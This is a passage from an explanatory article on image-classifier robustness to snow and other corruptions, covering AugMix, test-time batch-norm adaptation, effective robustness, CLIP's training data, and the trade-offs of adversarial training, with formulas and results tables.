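The combination made 23% fewer mistakes in artificial snow than ordinary training, but slightly more on clean pictures. The baseline was weak, though, since the ordinary ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich had tested earlier scored 78 in snow, only three points worse than AugMix alone.

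AugMix also made answers steadier. In sequences where artificial snow changes slightly from frame to frame, the ordinary network switched labels 66% as often as AlexNet. AugMix lowered this to 38%, and adding repainted pictures lowered it further to 32%.

### When augmentation resembles the test

Even when training leaves out the operation called blur, the training pictures can still resemble the test pictures. For example, blending several slightly shifted copies of a picture produces something much like motion blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) examines how much of the benefit comes from such similarities.

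They described each transformation by the average change it causes in a network's last internal layer, written *f*. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a}\; \left| f(a) - \bar{f}_{\text{corruption}} \right|$$

where *a* runs over many random alterations from the training scheme, and the last term is the average for the corruption. Only the closest alteration counts. This suits the way networks learn, because a few relevant examples can be enough. When the researchers trained on a mixture of two corruptions, the error on one of them stayed low until it had almost disappeared from the mixture.

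The researchers trained small networks with 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, a smaller distance was clearly associated with a lower error rate (a rank correlation above 0.6). They then built ten new corruptions that were as unlike ImageNet-C as possible but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50 networks.

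| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Ordinary and repainted pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7, then 1.9 |
| Noise in random patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1, then 9.4 |

DeepAugment makes altered pictures by changing the internal workings of an image-processing network. Adding noise to patches lost most of its benefit on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept about 60% of its benefit. AugMix cut the error rate from 68.6% to 43.2% on one kind of noise but made almost no difference on a corruption called "sparkles".

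A better score on artificial snow may therefore be weak evidence of better performance on real snow, unless real snow resembles something in the training pictures. Rotating and blending photographs doesn't reproduce buried lane markings or snow piled on car roofs. But Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many irrelevant alterations hurt much less than adding a few relevant ones helped. This favours training on a broad mixture of alterations that includes some realistic snow.

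### Adjusting to the weather during use

A network can also adapt after training by using the pictures it receives, without labels. The simplest method changes batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that subtracts a feature's average value and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Both numbers normally come from the training pictures.

Suppose a feature has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 on clear pictures, and snow turns every value *v* into 0.6*v* + 40. The average rises to 70 and the standard deviation falls to 12.

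| | Value | After normalisation with the old numbers | With the numbers for snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value, clear | 50 | 0 | – |
| The same, in snow | 70 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Strong response, clear | 90 | 2.0 | – |
| The same, in snow | 94 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

With the old numbers, the gap between an average and a strong response shrinks from 2.0 to 1.2. The new numbers restore the full gap in this example because the veil changes every value by the same rule, but they can't restore an edge that a snowflake has covered.

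In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues reported that this adjustment lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, measured relative to AlexNet's, from 76.7% to 62.2%. That is a large gain for a method that retrains no weights, but it works best on a group of pictures taken in similar conditions. If a car leaves a snowstorm and enters a tunnel, the averages from recent pictures no longer fit. A group with mostly pictures of trucks will also shift the averages, even in clear weather.

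Other methods also adjust some weights to make the network more confident about the new pictures. Without labels, this can also reinforce confident mistakes. Many vision transformers don't use batch normalisation, so they need a different form of adaptation.

### Accuracy above the usual line

A better network usually does better on unfamiliar pictures too, even if nobody has made it more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two effects. They plotted ImageNet accuracy against accuracy on a second test for 78 ordinary networks. On the repeated ImageNet test by Recht and colleagues, the networks fell almost exactly on a line, after a rescaling of both axes. Effective robustness is the height of a network above that line:

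$$\rho = \text{accuracy on the new test} - \beta(\text{accuracy on ImageNet})$$

β is the accuracy that the line predicts. For example, EfficientNet-L2, which was trained with 300 million extra pictures, gets about 88% of ImageNet right. An ordinary network with that accuracy would lose about 8.6 points on the repeated test, so β is 79.4%. EfficientNet-L2 lost only 7.5 points and scored 80.5%, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

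A network can move above the line and still become less accurate overall. On one collection of video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among the ResNet-50s, those with adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than those without it. They were more consistent from frame to frame but started from a lower accuracy.

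Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks and found that most methods designed to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural photographs, meaning accuracy above what a network's standard test score predicts. Only training on larger, more varied collections of pictures helped on several tests, and it didn't always work. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures scored slightly below the prediction.

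Effective robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on the repeated ImageNet test. For crafted perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. An average over many artificial corruptions is therefore a poor substitute for testing on new photographs. None of the natural tests isolated snow, however, so training on artificial snow could still help with real snow.

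### Why CLIP stood out

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP models scored much further above the line. They lost about 6 points on the repeated ImageNet test, while most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12. CLIP differed from those networks in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

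To test whether captions make networks more robust, researchers recovered the original text from the photo site Flickr for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some networks on the pictures with this text and others on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The two groups were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's models.

They then did the reverse, training a network without text on about 15 million Flickr pictures that do make CLIP more robust. Afterwards they taught it ImageNet's classes, using labels found by searching the pictures' captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on the unfamiliar tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. So a network could get nearly the same benefit from these pictures without learning to match them with sentences.

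The phrases that CLIP compares with each picture didn't explain its robustness either, nor did its loss function. Earlier experiments had found that training on a smaller random sample of the same pictures lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the kind of pictures in its training set.

The web pictures may simply have included close matches for the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues checked this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using a collection of sketches of ImageNet objects. For each sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every web picture that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million web pictures.

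CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP (68.3%) would be expected to score about 14% on them. Close matches therefore explained only about 5 points of CLIP's original lead of roughly 36 over that expected score.

But removing the sketches that most resemble a test picture leaves many other sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures remained after a comparable clean-up for six tests. They trained a program to tell photographs from such artwork, then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs. They also used the program to clean up the test sets.

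| CLIP's 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by artwork | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on artwork when it was trained without artwork. On unfamiliar photographs, such as those in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, this model was still as far above the line as a CLIP model trained on ordinary web pictures. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles therefore came from seeing those styles in training, though not necessarily with the same objects.

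Snow may work the same way. The web has many snowy photographs, so CLIP's training probably covers ordinary winter scenes well. Neither experiment removed those photographs, so neither can show how CLIP would handle weather absent from its training data.

Extra training pictures helped only a little in Zimmerli and colleagues' 2025 comparison, which would also fit the idea that variety matters more than quantity. Training on a wide range of winter scenes could help explain why mild artificial snow did little harm to the vision-language models in VLM-RobustBench (2026).

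### From random noise to a nearby error

Errors in snow and errors under crafted noise may be related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors under random noise and adversarial examples have a common origin. If a network mislabels even a small share of noisy copies of a picture, then, by a geometric argument, an image it mislabels probably lies very close to the clean picture.

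Suppose the decision boundary near a picture is flat and lies at a distance *d*. Random noise with standard deviation σ moves the picture in thousands of directions at once, but only movement straight towards the boundary matters. That movement follows a one-dimensional bell curve, so the share of noisy copies beyond the boundary is

$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

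with Φ the same bell-curve function as in randomised smoothing. For an error rate μ of 1% and σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean picture.

The noise is much longer because each of the *n* pixel values adds to its length, which is typically σ√*n*. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, that is 0.1 × 55.4, or about 5.5. Random noise of this length causes an error only once in a hundred tries, while a perturbation of length 0.23 in the right direction always reaches the boundary. With only three values, the noise would typically be about 0.17 long, which is shorter than that perturbation.

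Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors that projected gradient descent could find. The two roughly agreed for most test pictures. In one example, noise with a typical length of about 31, added to another photograph of a panda, made an ImageNet network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so the estimate can be far larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

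Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for any classifier, even one whose boundary isn't flat. If a network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of all the copies lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. The theorem limits the distance to an error from the noisy copies, not from the clean picture. A network that resists small perturbations of noisy pictures must therefore mislabel almost none of them.

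The two kinds of robustness also improved together in Ford and colleagues' experiments. Training with random noise moved the nearest errors further away, and adversarial training made networks more accurate in random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with random changes gave handwritten-digit networks almost no protection, but a small increase in distance could easily have gone unnoticed in their test. Their attack allowed perturbations with a length of up to 7, while Ford and colleagues measured distances of at most 1.

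The argument doesn't apply directly to snow, because it needs noise that spreads equally in every direction, whereas snow mostly brightens a picture and forms connected flakes and streaks. An error in heavy snow shows that the classifier gets the snowy picture wrong, but that picture may be far from the clear one, so the error doesn't by itself imply another one close to the clear picture.

### Why one cure doesn't fit both

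If crafted noise and natural changes caused failures for the same reason, adversarial training should help considerably with both. Hendrycks and colleagues compared adversarial training with AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the standard 15 corruptions, including snow, to CIFAR-10. The table shows error rates averaged over four networks.

| Training | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures | Increase in points |
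|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 29.0% | 23.6 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 9.9 |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 7.4 |

Adversarial training made the networks much less sensitive to corruption, but it also increased their errors on clean pictures so much that little of the benefit remained.

The average also hides losses on particular corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and changes in contrast. Training with random noise had a similar effect.

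They explained this by dividing a picture into frequencies. High frequencies are rapid changes from pixel to pixel, such as fine texture, and low frequencies are gradual changes across larger areas. Noise disturbs much of the fine detail and blur removes it, so a network that relies less on fine detail copes better with both. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect the broad pattern of light and dark, which this network relies on more.

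Falling snow disturbs fine detail with sharp flakes and streaks, and distant snow produces a haze much like fog. Adversarial training might therefore help with the flakes but hurt with the haze, so its overall effect could depend on the storm. This fits the traffic-sign experiment, where adversarial training gave no clear protection in heavy snow, although that experiment didn't separate the flakes from the haze.

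The blur-like first layer that Nie and colleagues found in adversarially trained CLIP models in 2026 also favours coarse patterns. The next stage of those models, which weights each part of the picture, favoured blank white areas. It also responded almost identically to different pictures. Its outputs for a random picture and a plain white one had an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. The researchers think white areas are useful because small perturbations barely affect them. Snow is often a large white area too, but it isn't clear whether the models' preference for white makes a snowy background more misleading.

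Adversarial training can also increase a network's reliance on background shortcuts. Suppose an animal's fur contributes 0.02 to one feature and snow on the ground contributes 0.30 to another. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.03 can reverse the evidence from the fur but can only reduce the evidence from the snow to 0.27. A network trained against this attacker therefore learns to rely on the snow.

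*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) proves for a simple linear model that adversarial training can increase reliance on a misleading cue. When the crafted noise is limited in L∞ norm, this happens only if the misleading cue is larger in scale than the genuine one. In tests on five collections of pictures, 20 adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did. If wolves in the training pictures usually stand in snow, an adversarially trained network could be harder to fool with faint noise but more likely to call a husky in snow a wolf.

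A model that resists one misleading cue may not resist another. Mohammad and Younis measured how strongly 18 vision-language models relied on the surrounding scene and on false text pasted into the picture. Models that relied less on one didn't generally rely less on the other (rank correlation −0.34, 95% confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20), so a developer would need to test for each weakness separately.
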